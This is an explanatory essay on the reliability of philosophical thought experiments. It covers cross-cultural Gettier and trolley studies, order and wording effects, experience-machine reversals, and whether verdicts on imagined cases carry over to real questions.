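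The researchers asked participants in four countries, in two ways, whether the man in the imagined case knows. Given a choice between "he knows" and "he doesn't know", most of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that he knows. When the choice was between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", a clear majority in each country denied that he knows, and the countries did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that the usual Bengali word for "know" also covers some of what English speakers call believing.

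*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) analyses 2,230 people's answers to questions about the hospital story, collected in 17 languages at 24 sites in 23 countries. On the second question, between about 70 and 90 per cent of people at every site but one denied that Paul knows. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel. On the plain question, neither answer had a clear majority at roughly half the sites, and most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that Paul knows.

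So the wording of the question mattered at least as much as the country. The second wording may be a leading question, since it gives people a tactful way to say that Paul is wrong. The 2015 study has some evidence against this. It included a case in which a man looks at a red table in good light, and people were far less likely to say that he only feels like he knows. The larger study had no such comparison.

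In the most recent large test, *Registered Replication Report*, Hall and colleagues (2024) gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 regions. People were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case than in a matching Gettier case. The effect varied between stories and was smallest in the one taken from an earlier experiment that had reported no difference. Schmidt and colleagues (2024), discussing these results, warn against explaining an effect before it is clearly established. Some national differences may remain. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, compares stories in which the evidence is genuine with stories in which it only appears to be. People are usually less willing to credit someone with knowledge when the evidence is only apparent, but not all of the results were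 consistent with this effect being the same in both countries.

The 2001 finding that most people in some cultures reject the Gettier verdict has therefore not held up. Individuals still differ. In the 24-site study, people who did well on a short test of sums with tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with the philosophers, and people who described themselves as conscientious were less likely to. If 80 per cent of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knows, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would deny it. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Men and women did not differ, although earlier reports had suggested they might.

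### The trolley in 42 countries

Moral verdicts vary more. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 visitors to a website to judge three trolley cases in random order. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent would turn the trolley in the switch case, 72 per cent would turn it in Thomson's loop case, where the side track rejoins the main line, and 51 per cent would push the man in the footbridge case.

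The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages differed a good deal, and people in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends. The researchers suggest that approving of such a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. If so, some of these answers may partly reflect concern about reputation.

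The visitors were also far from typical. About a third were young, college-educated men, which may help explain why half the answers favoured pushing a man to his death. Philosophers usually say that most people reject pushing him.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied what makes the footbridge case seem worse. They recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries but left 80.6 per cent of them out of the main analysis, because more than half already knew about such dilemmas and many others failed attention checks. Those who remained rated how acceptable a sacrifice was on a nine-point scale. When the killer had to use physical force, the rating fell by 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in a third group that the researchers call Southern. Including the people who knew the dilemmas did not change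 this conclusion.

This is awkward for anyone who uses the footbridge case to support the doctrine of double effect, because whether a death is intended or only foreseen does not depend on whether the killer uses muscular force. Bago and colleagues found that force mattered more when the plan required the victim's death, as it does on the footbridge, but the evidence for this was strong only in the West and was inconclusive in the East.

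Surveys from smaller societies are rare. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, mentions one from a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, where people were less inclined than Canadians to choose the greater good. Much like Awad's team, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) concludes from the findings so far that societies rank the cases in the same order but differ in how readily they accept the sacrifice. It adds that nobody has shown why the ranking is shared. Awad and colleagues had attributed it to basic features of human thinking rather than cultural norms, but norms common to all societies could also produce it.

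### The case that comes first

An order effect occurs when people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of about the same size in philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers know the famous cases and compare them as part of their work.

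Three years later, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the other case, the agent either pushed a man in front of a runaway boxcar or pulled a lever that dropped him into its path.

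People who saw the switch case first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. Those who saw it second gave it 4.2, just on the bad side. Ratings of the pushing case hardly changed, averaging 5.5 in one order and 5.2 in the other. As a result, 24 per cent of people who saw the switch case first rated pushing and switching as equally bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the pushing case first.

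The philosophers were no less affected by the order of the cases than the others. Among professors specialising in ethics, the proportion who gave both of their cases the same rating rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch case came second. The other philosophers showed a smaller shift, but with only 99 specialists the difference could be due to chance. Order effects were no smaller among those who claimed expertise on these cases, or among those who said they already had a settled opinion. Half of the participants were also told to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the story, and had to wait fifteen seconds before each answer. They took about twice as long as the rest, but their order effects were just as large.

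This matters for any argument that presents a series of cases. Suppose an author wants to convince us that it is wrong to turn the trolley. She starts with the surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor, followed by the man pushed off the footbridge, a man dropped through a trapdoor, the loop, and the switch. At each step she asks what has changed, and readers who condemned the last case feel some pressure to condemn the next. An author who thinks that pushing the man is fine can present the same cases in the opposite order. Judging by Schwitzgebel and Cushman's figures, the first author will probably have more success, because readers change their verdict on the switch much more easily than their verdict on the footbridge. In both series, the later verdicts depend partly on the earlier ones, so the five verdicts are not independent pieces of evidence.

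One reply is that this is not irrational. Someone who has just refused to push a man has been reminded of an objection to killing one person to save five, and may reasonably apply it to the switch. But both groups had read the same two cases by the end, so their views should then have been the same. On one measure they were about the same, since 59 per cent of the philosophers who had seen the switch first accepted the doctrine of double effect afterwards, as did 62 per cent of those who had seen it second. The 2012 study had found a gap of 16 percentage points on this question, which the later one did not replicate. Order clearly changes people's verdicts on cases, but it is less clear that it changes the principles they take from them.

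### The same numbers in different words

The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording, using a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme will save 200 of them, while the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths, with 600 people dying under the first.

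In this story and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79 per cent when they read about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Philosophers who knew about this effect in advance were not detectably less susceptible to it.

Perhaps people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600". It would then make sense to avoid the gamble in the first version and take it in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation. People who had just answered a problem in one wording gave less lopsided answers to the next problem in the other wording. That should not happen if each wording has its own meaning. Experts who know the puzzle would probably also read the numbers as exact.

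Even the choice of pronoun can affect the verdict. In an experiment by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe, philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they were asked to imagine themselves or someone else doing it. Non-philosophers showed a difference of about the same size, but in the opposite direction.

### Attachment to how things are

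In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. If so, something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Many philosophers have used the case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly.

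In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug into an experience machine partly because they would have to give up the life they have, so he reversed the story. A stranger tells you that you have been in an experience machine all along by mistake. You can either stay in it, with no memory of this conversation, or return to reality.

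In one study, students considered three versions of a story in which they could stay in a machine or return to their real lives. When they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When the story told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent did, and when they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

If people valued contact with reality as much as the usual reaction to Nozick's case suggests, most should have left De Brigard's machine for a real life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. This "status quo bias" would explain both why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine and why many choose to stay in De Brigard's.

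The results support hedonism less than they may seem to. Nozick only needed reality to matter to some degree, and people can care about it without preferring a real prison to an imaginary home. Wanting to stay with your children, even after a stranger has told you that they are part of a program, is also not obviously a bias. But the reversed case does show that refusing to plug in is weak evidence of what people value, because a wish to avoid upheaval would lead to the same answer.

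Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). He asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half his life in such a machine without knowing it. Most of Weijers's participants rejected Nozick's original offer but split almost evenly over what would be best for the stranger.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more general check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone thinks it would be bad if a drug made everybody more intelligent. We can ask them whether it would also be bad if everybody became less intelligent. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one, and they should give a reason. Without a reason, we should suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present one.

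There may well be a reason, since evolution could have settled on a good compromise between intelligence and something else, or the change itself could be expensive or risky. To answer these replies, Bostrom and Ord add a second step. A chemical has leaked into the water supply and will slowly make everyone less intelligent, but we can cancel its effect with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears from the water, so unless we do something, everyone will become more intelligent than they are now. Should we damage our own brains to prevent this? Someone who says no has accepted higher intelligence in a case where keeping things as they are would take effort. If they still object to the drug, they need an objection that doesn't also apply to the treatment, such as the risk of taking the drug.

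The test works best for things that can go up or down, such as intelligence or lifespan. It is harder to apply to the footbridge case, because pushing the man has no obvious opposite.

### Whether to suspend judgement

Edouard Machery, who led the two large Gettier studies, argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers' cases tend to have features that make our judgement unreliable. They are unusual, they separate things that normally go together, as when a belief is both well supported and true by luck, and they mix the point at issue with vivid but irrelevant details. He thinks we should suspend judgement about such cases. He and his colleagues also argue that if two groups disagree about a case and we have no reason to prefer one group's verdict, we should accept neither.

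Joshua Knobe, by contrast, argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) that later research has mostly failed to confirm the early reports of instability. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich replied that he had chosen his studies selectively and that a wider look at the literature shows plenty of variation between groups.

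Part of this disagreement is about what counts as stable. In the trolley data, the ranking of the three cases is the same in 42 countries, as Knobe would expect, but the level of approval varies, as Machery and Stich would expect. Which one matters depends on the argument. Foot and Thomson wanted to explain why one killing seems worse than another, and a stable ranking is enough for that. Someone who argues that turning the trolley is permissible because nearly everyone thinks so also needs the level of approval to be similar across countries.

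Other philosophers deny that the surveys measure the right thing. Kirk Ludwig argued in 2007 that a quick answer on a questionnaire may reflect a misreading, a guess about what the researcher wants, or a loose use of a word, whereas philosophers rely on judgements that come from understanding the relevant concept and thinking carefully about the case. The 24-site study gives him some support, since the same people answered differently when the question separated knowing from feeling sure, and people who were better at checking their first thoughts agreed with philosophers more often. But Ludwig's defence implies that philosophers who think carefully should be harder to sway, and in the 2015 study they were not.

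Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers' evidence is about the imagined case, not about people's minds. The evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is that Smith doesn't know, not that most people are inclined to say so, just as a biologist's evidence is about the animals and not about what visitors to the zoo believe. This is right, but anything that makes our judgement unreliable still matters, because we can find out whether Smith knows only by judging the case.

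He also argues that philosophers are trained to judge cases, and that critics must show this training fails before they can apply results from untrained people to experts. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* points out that this was easy to test, because researchers could give philosophers the same cases that had caused problems for other people. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann did so with five known biases. They reported in 2022 that ethicists were subject to some of them too, but did slightly better than other people in some cases, so training may help a little. However, these tests are mostly about ethics and risk, and they provide less evidence about whether epistemologists are good at judging Gettier cases.

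Machery's advice is too sweeping if it covers every unusual case. Paul's search for his wife is unusual, and it separates luck from good evidence in the way that worries Machery, yet most people at 23 of 24 sites reached the same verdict once the question was clear. The footbridge verdict barely moved when the order changed, while the switch verdict moved by a point. It makes more sense to suspend judgement on the verdicts that change than on all of them. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct, since almost everyone is wrong about the rod and the slot in Norton's example from relativity.

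Dowding notes that disagreement about a verdict is a serious problem for someone who wants a single moral theory that holds for everyone, and that how serious it is for others depends on their project. Someone who only wants to work out what her own principles commit her to can start from her own verdict, even if one person in five rejects it. She still has to worry about the order and wording of cases, because those can change her own answer.

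### Checking a verdict

When an argument presents several cases in a row, a reader can start from the last one and work backwards. This works better on a first reading, before the verdicts on earlier cases can influence the later ones. Someone who has already read the whole series can show it to a friend in reverse order. If the friend's verdicts differ from the reader's, the argument needs a reason to prefer its own order.

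In a minute, we can reword a case so that it describes survivors instead of deaths, involves a stranger instead of "you", or asks "does she know, or does she only think she knows?" instead of "does she know?" In De Brigard's and Weijers's experiments, the useful change was to what the people in the case already had. When judging a proposal to change something, we can make the same kind of switch by asking whether we would choose the present arrangement if we were used to the alternative.

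It also helps to ask people who haven't heard the conclusion, won't have to live with the result, and haven't defended a theory that depends on it. A few friends can reveal that a story is ambiguous, but they can't establish what most people think, as the 23 students in New Jersey showed. Asking people for their reasons is useful too, since some refuse Nozick's machine only because they expect it to break down.

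Finally, readers can write down how confident they are in their verdict before they read the rest of the argument. In 2010, Jennifer Wright found that students' verdicts on the Truetemp case changed with the order of the cases, but their verdicts on clear examples of knowledge and ignorance did not. The students were also more confident about the clear examples. Low confidence is therefore a good reason not to rely much on a verdict, but high confidence is not as good a reason to trust one. When Machery and colleagues looked only at confident answers to the hospital story, the differences between sites and personalities were much the same. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers who said their opinions were already stable changed their ratings as much as other participants did.

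## Whether the verdict carries over to the real question

A verdict that stays the same when the order and wording change may still hold only for the imagined case. A thought experiment has external validity to the extent that a correct verdict on its scenario is also correct for other cases, including the real ones the target question is about. Dowding illustrates this with an imaginary study in which researchers show people a candidate's election address next to a photograph and vary only the candidate's hair colour. They might find a small effect in the laboratory that disappears in a real election, where voters know far more about the candidates and may never notice their hair.

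James Wilson, who compared thought experiments with medical trials, describes two ways a thought experiment can lack external validity. A moral consideration may count differently in another setting, or different causes may be at work there, so that an act with good results in the scenario has bad results elsewhere.

### Two drowned cousins

James Rachels published the standard example of the first problem in 1975. The American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a dying patient die. Rachels thought this policy depended on the belief that killing is in itself worse than letting die, so he described two cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die.

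Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones would gain in the same way if his own young cousin died, and he creeps into the bathroom planning to drown him. Just then the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

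Smith killed and Jones only let die, but few readers think Jones behaved better. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die is not important in itself, so doctors cannot use it to defend their policy.

To apply his verdict about the bathroom case to the hospital, Rachels has to assume that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. Shelly Kagan named this assumption the "ubiquity thesis" in 1988 and argued that we have no good reason to believe it. It would be true if each consideration added or subtracted a fixed amount and the total decided how bad an act was. But many things don't add up like that. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the examples of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of little use apart, and of tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

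One consideration can also cancel another. A switch makes no difference to an unplugged lamp, though it does when the lamp is plugged in. Self-defence may similarly cancel the moral difference between killing and letting die. If a man runs at you with an axe, you may push him into a pit, and you may also keep quiet while he runs into it. Killing him seems no worse than letting him die, but that doesn't show that pushing an innocent walker into the pit is no worse than failing to pull her out.

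Philippa Foot later described a pair of cases that gives the opposite result to Rachels's. Some people are driving to the coast to save five others from the rising tide. In one version, they hear about one person in danger elsewhere and drive on, because they cannot save everyone. In the other, that person is trapped on the road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. If they drive on, one person dies and five live in either version, and their intentions are good in both. Yet most people think the drivers may continue in the first version and must stop in the second.

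Perhaps the difference between killing and letting die does not show up in the bathroom cases because both men wanted a child dead and were ready to kill him. That is so bad that a smaller difference between them may be hard to see, just as lighting a candle makes no visible difference in full sunlight. If so, even if moral considerations simply add up, the pair of cases would still mislead us about doctors who stop treatment, since they do not have a motive like that.

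Another argument by Rachels in the same article avoids the problem. A patient with incurable throat cancer is in terrible pain and asks to die. If the doctors stop treatment, he may suffer for days, whereas an injection would end his pain at once. This case is already set in a hospital, so its verdict carries over much more easily to the real question.

### How often context matters

Frances Kamm, who invented the case of the rescuer with long arms, allows for this difficulty in her method. Her principle of contextual interaction holds that a factor can have different effects in different contexts. A single pair of cases like Rachels's therefore can't prove that killing is never worse in itself than letting die, although a single pair like Foot's can refute that claim.

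Jonathan Dancy doubts that we can carry any principle from one case to the next. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to give it back to you. If I then find out that you stole it from a library, I have no reason at all to give it back to you. Dancy thinks that any moral consideration can change in this way. A real situation has many more features than an imagined one, and any of the extra features might change how the others count.

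This would be as much a problem for learning from experience as for thought experiments, since no two real situations are exactly alike either. Dancy can reply that experience trains our judgement without giving us principles, but then imagined cases might train it too.

Roy Sorensen answers that if such interactions are rare, mild vigilance is enough. Most of us treat medicines this way: we know that some of them interact, so we read the leaflet, but we don't refuse to take two at once.

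How far this helps depends on how many considerations there are. Suppose one pair of medicines in a hundred interacts badly. Someone who takes two medicines has a 1 per cent chance of a bad interaction. Someone who takes ten is taking 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one interacts badly is about 36 per cent. Writers of scenarios usually remove all but two or three moral considerations, while the real problem may have ten.

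Some interactions are common. Consent can distinguish surgery or a boxing match from an assault, and a doctor has duties to a patient that a stranger does not have. Rachels's boys did not ask to die and were not anyone's patients, so even a mildly careful reader could have noticed that his verdict might not carry over to a hospital.

### When the causes differ

Social scientists have seen Wilson's second problem in real trials. In the late 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to small classes of 13 to 17 or ordinary classes of 22 to 25. The pupils in small classes did better. In 1996, California began paying schools to cut class sizes for their youngest pupils from about 30 to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year. Evaluators found little improvement that they could attribute to the change.

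Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie attribute the failure in California to a shortage of rooms and qualified teachers, which small classes need in order to work. The Tennessee schools had enough of both, but California expanded the programme so fast that schools hired thousands of teachers without full qualifications and took space from libraries, music and special education. In *Putting the ‘Experiment’ back into the ‘Thought Experiment’*, Sartori (2023) retells another of Cartwright's examples, a programme that taught mothers about nutrition. It gave promising results in part of India but failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law had more control over the shopping.

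A thought experiment has the same weakness in a more extreme form, because its author can declare what causes what. In a case the philosopher Johann Frick published in 2015, a virus will kill a million children unless we act, and we can produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine A will save every child, but each will walk with a limp for life. Vaccine B will protect 999,000 children completely but do nothing for the other 1,000, who have an unusual gene. We know who they are, and they are certain to die if we choose B.

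Frick defends contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. An objection to dying is stronger than an objection to limping, so on this view we must choose A, no matter how many children will limp.

Frick then changes the case so that nobody knows which 1,000 children B will fail to protect. Each child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying under B and is certain to limp under A. B seems the better bet for every child, and Frick thinks we may choose it. He also concludes that identified people have a stronger claim to our help than unidentified ones.

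Frick gets these results by taking the *ex ante* approach, which compares each child's prospects before anybody knows the outcome. Other contractualists take the *ex post* approach, which compares the outcomes themselves. Since some child is sure to die under B, they seem committed to A in both versions. Suikkanen reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that both approaches face problems.

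Real viruses do not infect everybody. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that an unprotected child has a 5 per cent chance of infection and that every infection is fatal. Suppose also that A turns each of these deaths into a limp. The totals become much smaller:

| | If we choose A | If we choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Frick's case | 1,000,000 children limp | 1,000 children die, and we know their names |
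| With the invented figures | about 50,000 children limp | about 50 children die, and nobody can name them |

The 50 deaths will be among the 1,000 children with the gene. We can list those 1,000, but each has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, and nobody can tell which will die.

Frick's first conclusion still holds in theory. A child with the gene now faces a 5 per cent chance of death under B and a 5 per cent chance of a limp under A. Other children can object only to a 5 per cent chance of a limp under A, so the strongest objection is still to B. But the conclusion is now much less persuasive, since Frick's case is so disturbing partly because we would be choosing the death of children we could name.

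The second conclusion still holds. If no test for the gene exists, each child has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying under B and a 1 in 20 chance of limping under A. The risk of a limp is a thousand times the risk of death, as in Frick's version, and many parents would choose B.

The priority for identified people does worst. It is unclear whether the 50 children who will die count as identified, since we know which group they belong to but not who they are. A better genetic test might narrow the group to 200, so the priority is at most a matter of degree. It also has the strange consequence that we must choose A if the clinic tests for the gene but may choose B if it never buys the test, although the same 50 children would die under B either way. Suikkanen makes a similar complaint about *ex ante* views in general, and Rüger argues that Frick's argument for the priority is unsound.

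In practice even the first conclusion might not hold. If 999 children in every 1,000 are immune, a virus that spreads from child to child will hardly spread, so the risk for the others could fall far below 5 per cent. A government would also try to make 1,000 doses of A for the children with the gene and give everybody else B, which would mean about 50 limps and no deaths. Frick was entitled to rule this out by stipulating that we can produce only one vaccine, because he wanted to know how to weigh one person's loss against another's. A health minister who used his verdict to choose a vaccine would be making California's mistake.

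Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more broadly that many of the principles contractualists have proposed to avoid adding up harms and benefits across people do so anyway, under another name. The others, Fried argues, work only in "a handful of oddball cases" and would forbid all action if we applied them to everyday conduct that puts other people at some risk. Driving to a concert, for instance, slightly endangers pedestrians for the driver's pleasure. Frick's *ex ante* approach is meant to allow such risks by discounting an objection when the harm is unlikely, so the dispute is about whether it can do this without adding up harms and benefits across people.

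Dowding thinks the verdict on any case that relies on certainty fails to carry over, because nothing in the real world is certain. His example is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about a brother and sister who sleep together once, with reliable contraception, and keep it secret. The story rules out every bad consequence. Dowding says even if we accept that these two did nothing wrong, we learn nothing about real siblings, who cannot be sure about contraception, secrecy or their own feelings later.

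He is right about the siblings, because the risks are a large part of the ordinary objection to incest. But the rule is too strict. Frick's second conclusion also came from a case that assumed certainty, and it survived when we replaced the certainties with probabilities. A better test is to put realistic figures into the case and see whether the verdict changes.

### Mice, meals and what people really do

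A psychologist may want a thought experiment to carry over in another sense, by predicting how people would behave. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a version of the switch case. Students came into a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. Although the machine never shocked any mice, the experimenter said that in twenty seconds it would give the five a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse.

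Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16 per cent did not press the button. Another 83 students only read about the cages, and 34 per cent of them said they would not press it.

All the students had judged ten imaginary dilemmas in which sacrificing someone would save others. Those who found such sacrifices more acceptable were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice. The odds ratio was 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection. For the real mice it was 1.35, which could easily have been due to chance. But students who had approved of sacrifices in the dilemmas pressed the real button faster and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

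When asked afterwards how sure they had been that there would be no shocks, the students gave an average answer of 55 per cent. Most had still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. The groups also differed in timing. Students in the real experiment met the mice a week or two after answering the ten dilemmas, while the other group seem to have answered everything in one sitting, which may have made their answers more consistent.

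Evans and Brandt (2019) found a flaw in the analysis. One connection was statistically significant and the other was not, but that does not show that they differ. When Evans and Brandt compared the two connections directly, the difference was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point and said that the study had been too small for this comparison, but they still thought that it gave good evidence against a sizeable connection in the real case.

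In an earlier experiment with children, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) had found that people were less willing to sacrifice one for five when the choice was real, whereas with mice they were more willing. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. Among people asked what they would do, 91 per cent of British and 73 per cent of Chinese participants said they would click. When the meals were real, 80 per cent of British and 49 per cent of Chinese participants did.

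Bostyn and Roets point out that the mice were in the room, whereas the orphans were on another continent and lost only a bonus that the experiment had provided, weeks later. That may explain the difference. We also cannot correct hypothetical answers by adding a fixed amount, because we don't know in advance which way the error will go. In 2025 Bostyn and colleagues reported a version in which the shocks were for human volunteers, and this time answers to the usual dilemmas did predict people's choices to some extent.

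Other critics questioned what the experiment with mice was supposed to prove. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, argue that trolley cases are for studying how the same person judges different cases, such as the switch and the footbridge, not for predicting how different people will act. Białek and colleagues (2019) add that although few of us ever face such a choice, we all judge people who do.

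Christopher Bauman and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that moral psychologists relied too heavily on trolley cases. They said that people tend to find these cases funny, that the cases are unlike the moral problems most of us meet, and that they may not prompt the same thoughts and feelings as those problems do. Bostyn's students, who watched a timer count down beside two cages, were probably not amused, and 59 of them gave the highest possible rating for discomfort. Their discomfort supports Bauman's complaint, but the experiment's two odds ratios do not.

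This is a problem for anyone who uses trolley cases to forecast behaviour. It matters much less to Foot or Thomson, who asked what the bystander may do. In another experiment with the Ugandan meals, more people thought it permissible to click the switch than to drag one child's photograph into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. When people had to act, their choices did not differ significantly between the two cases. We would not conclude that the two acts are equally permissible, just as we would not conclude that keeping a lost wallet is fine even if most people did it.

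### Maps, hubs and Singer's pond

Sartori explains when a thought experiment in science carries over by comparing it with a map. A map represents a particular place and shows only some of its features. We use its key to translate what we see, so that a centimetre on paper becomes a kilometre on the ground. The map is accurate if the place has the features we read off using the key. Sartori similarly defines the external validity of a thought experiment as accurate representation of a target. A scenario can therefore be valid for one target or feature but not for another.

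In Galileo's thought experiment, a ball rolls down a frictionless track and rises to exactly the same height on the other side. To apply this to a skateboarder on a real ramp, we have to change "exactly the same height" to "nearly the same height". Galileo also concluded that the ball would roll for ever on a flat track, which we have to translate from a claim about what happens into one about what would happen if no force acted on the ball. Both translated claims are true, although the track does not exist.

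The conclusion we draw about the real world can differ a good deal from what happens in the imagined case. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny demon who guards a door between two halves of a box of gas and lets only the fast molecules through to one side. That side gets hotter and the other colder without anyone doing work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. We conclude that the law is statistical, so exceptions are possible but extremely unlikely, rather than that real boxes of gas behave like this.

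Sartori says there is no general recipe for knowing whether a key is the right one, and that most of the evidence comes from outside the thought experiment. Real experiments also need outside evidence. Someone who studies memory in mice cannot tell from the mice alone whether the results hold for people, and needs to know how similar mouse and human brains are. El Skaf and Stuart say in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* that few philosophers have analysed thought experiments as representations of a target in this way.

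Sartori limits the account to science and doubts that moral cases represent anything in this sense. In the vaccine case, for example, we can translate "certain to die" into "has a 5 per cent chance of dying", but we also need to translate "we must choose A". No measurement will tell us whether we have done that correctly, whereas we can check the case of Galileo's track by rolling a ball.

Slavny and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a simple moral case can still serve as a hub, with many real cases connected to it like spokes. They took the idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had proposed it for scientific models. We work out exactly what is true of the simple case, then apply it, with adjustments, to messier cases that share its structure. For example, the law of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction. Real levers bend and have friction, but an engineer can calculate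 how much difference this makes, or ignore it if the simple answer is accurate enough.

Their example of a moral hub is a 1972 case by Peter Singer. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it. You ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do so. He argued that the principle applies even when the people in need are far away or many others could also help. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, not charity.

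Dowding tests the proposal on this case and thinks it fails. The pond contains one child, whom you can save immediately, whereas the world's poor are very many and their situation is not a single emergency. Suppose you found a child drowning in the pond every day. If each rescue ruined £200 worth of clothes, you would lose £73,000 a year. Well before then, you would probably try to persuade other people to help you build a fence. For poverty, the equivalent of the fence is changing the institutions that keep people poor, which is different from giving them aid. Dowding does not blame Singer, who used the pond to open an argument and spent much of the rest of it on such differences. But Dowding concludes that a hub must share its structure with the real cases, and that only cases we can write out formally, like Estlund's two doctors, meet this standard.

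That leaves very few moral hubs, and the fence is a weaker objection to Singer than it looks. Someone who builds a fence agrees that we must do something about drowning children and disagrees only about what to do. The duty to help carries over to the real question, though the advice to help by giving money may not.

We can test the other differences by adding them to the pond case. If ten people are standing around the pond doing nothing, you should still wade in. If the child is far away and you can operate a rescue machine from home, you should probably still do it. But by Kamm's principle, differences that change nothing separately might matter together. Suppose there are a hundred children in the water every morning and a hundred people on the bank, of whom only you ever go in. People who agree about Singer's pond disagree about whether you may go to work after pulling out one child,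 or thirty. This case is much closer to the situation of somebody deciding how much to give.

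## Testing what-if claims about history and policy

Anyone who blames a shortage of qualified teachers for the failure of California's smaller classes is also saying that the classes would have worked better with enough qualified teachers. That never happened, so the claim is about an imagined case, even though it sounds like an ordinary statement about the past. Historians and officials often make such claims. Unlike a philosopher inventing a trolley case, they can't make up the details, because they want to know what would have happened in the real world with one thing changed.

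### Why causes involve counterfactuals

To say that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 caused the First World War is to say at least that the war would have been less likely without it. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to support a causal claim. We can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and argue about what would have followed, or we can look for real cases that are similar except that the cause is missing and check whether the effect is missing too.

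Comparing real cases also depends on a counterfactual, even though it looks safer. Suppose we find that countries whose generals believed in attacking first fought more wars than others. This shows that the belief causes war only if the other causes of war would have been the same had the generals believed something else. Random assignment deals with this problem in an experiment, but nobody randomly assigned military doctrines to European armies.

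Sometimes an event causes an outcome that would have happened without it. Several armed conspirators were in Sarajevo on the day Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand. If one of the others would have killed the archduke had Princip missed, Princip's shot still caused his death.

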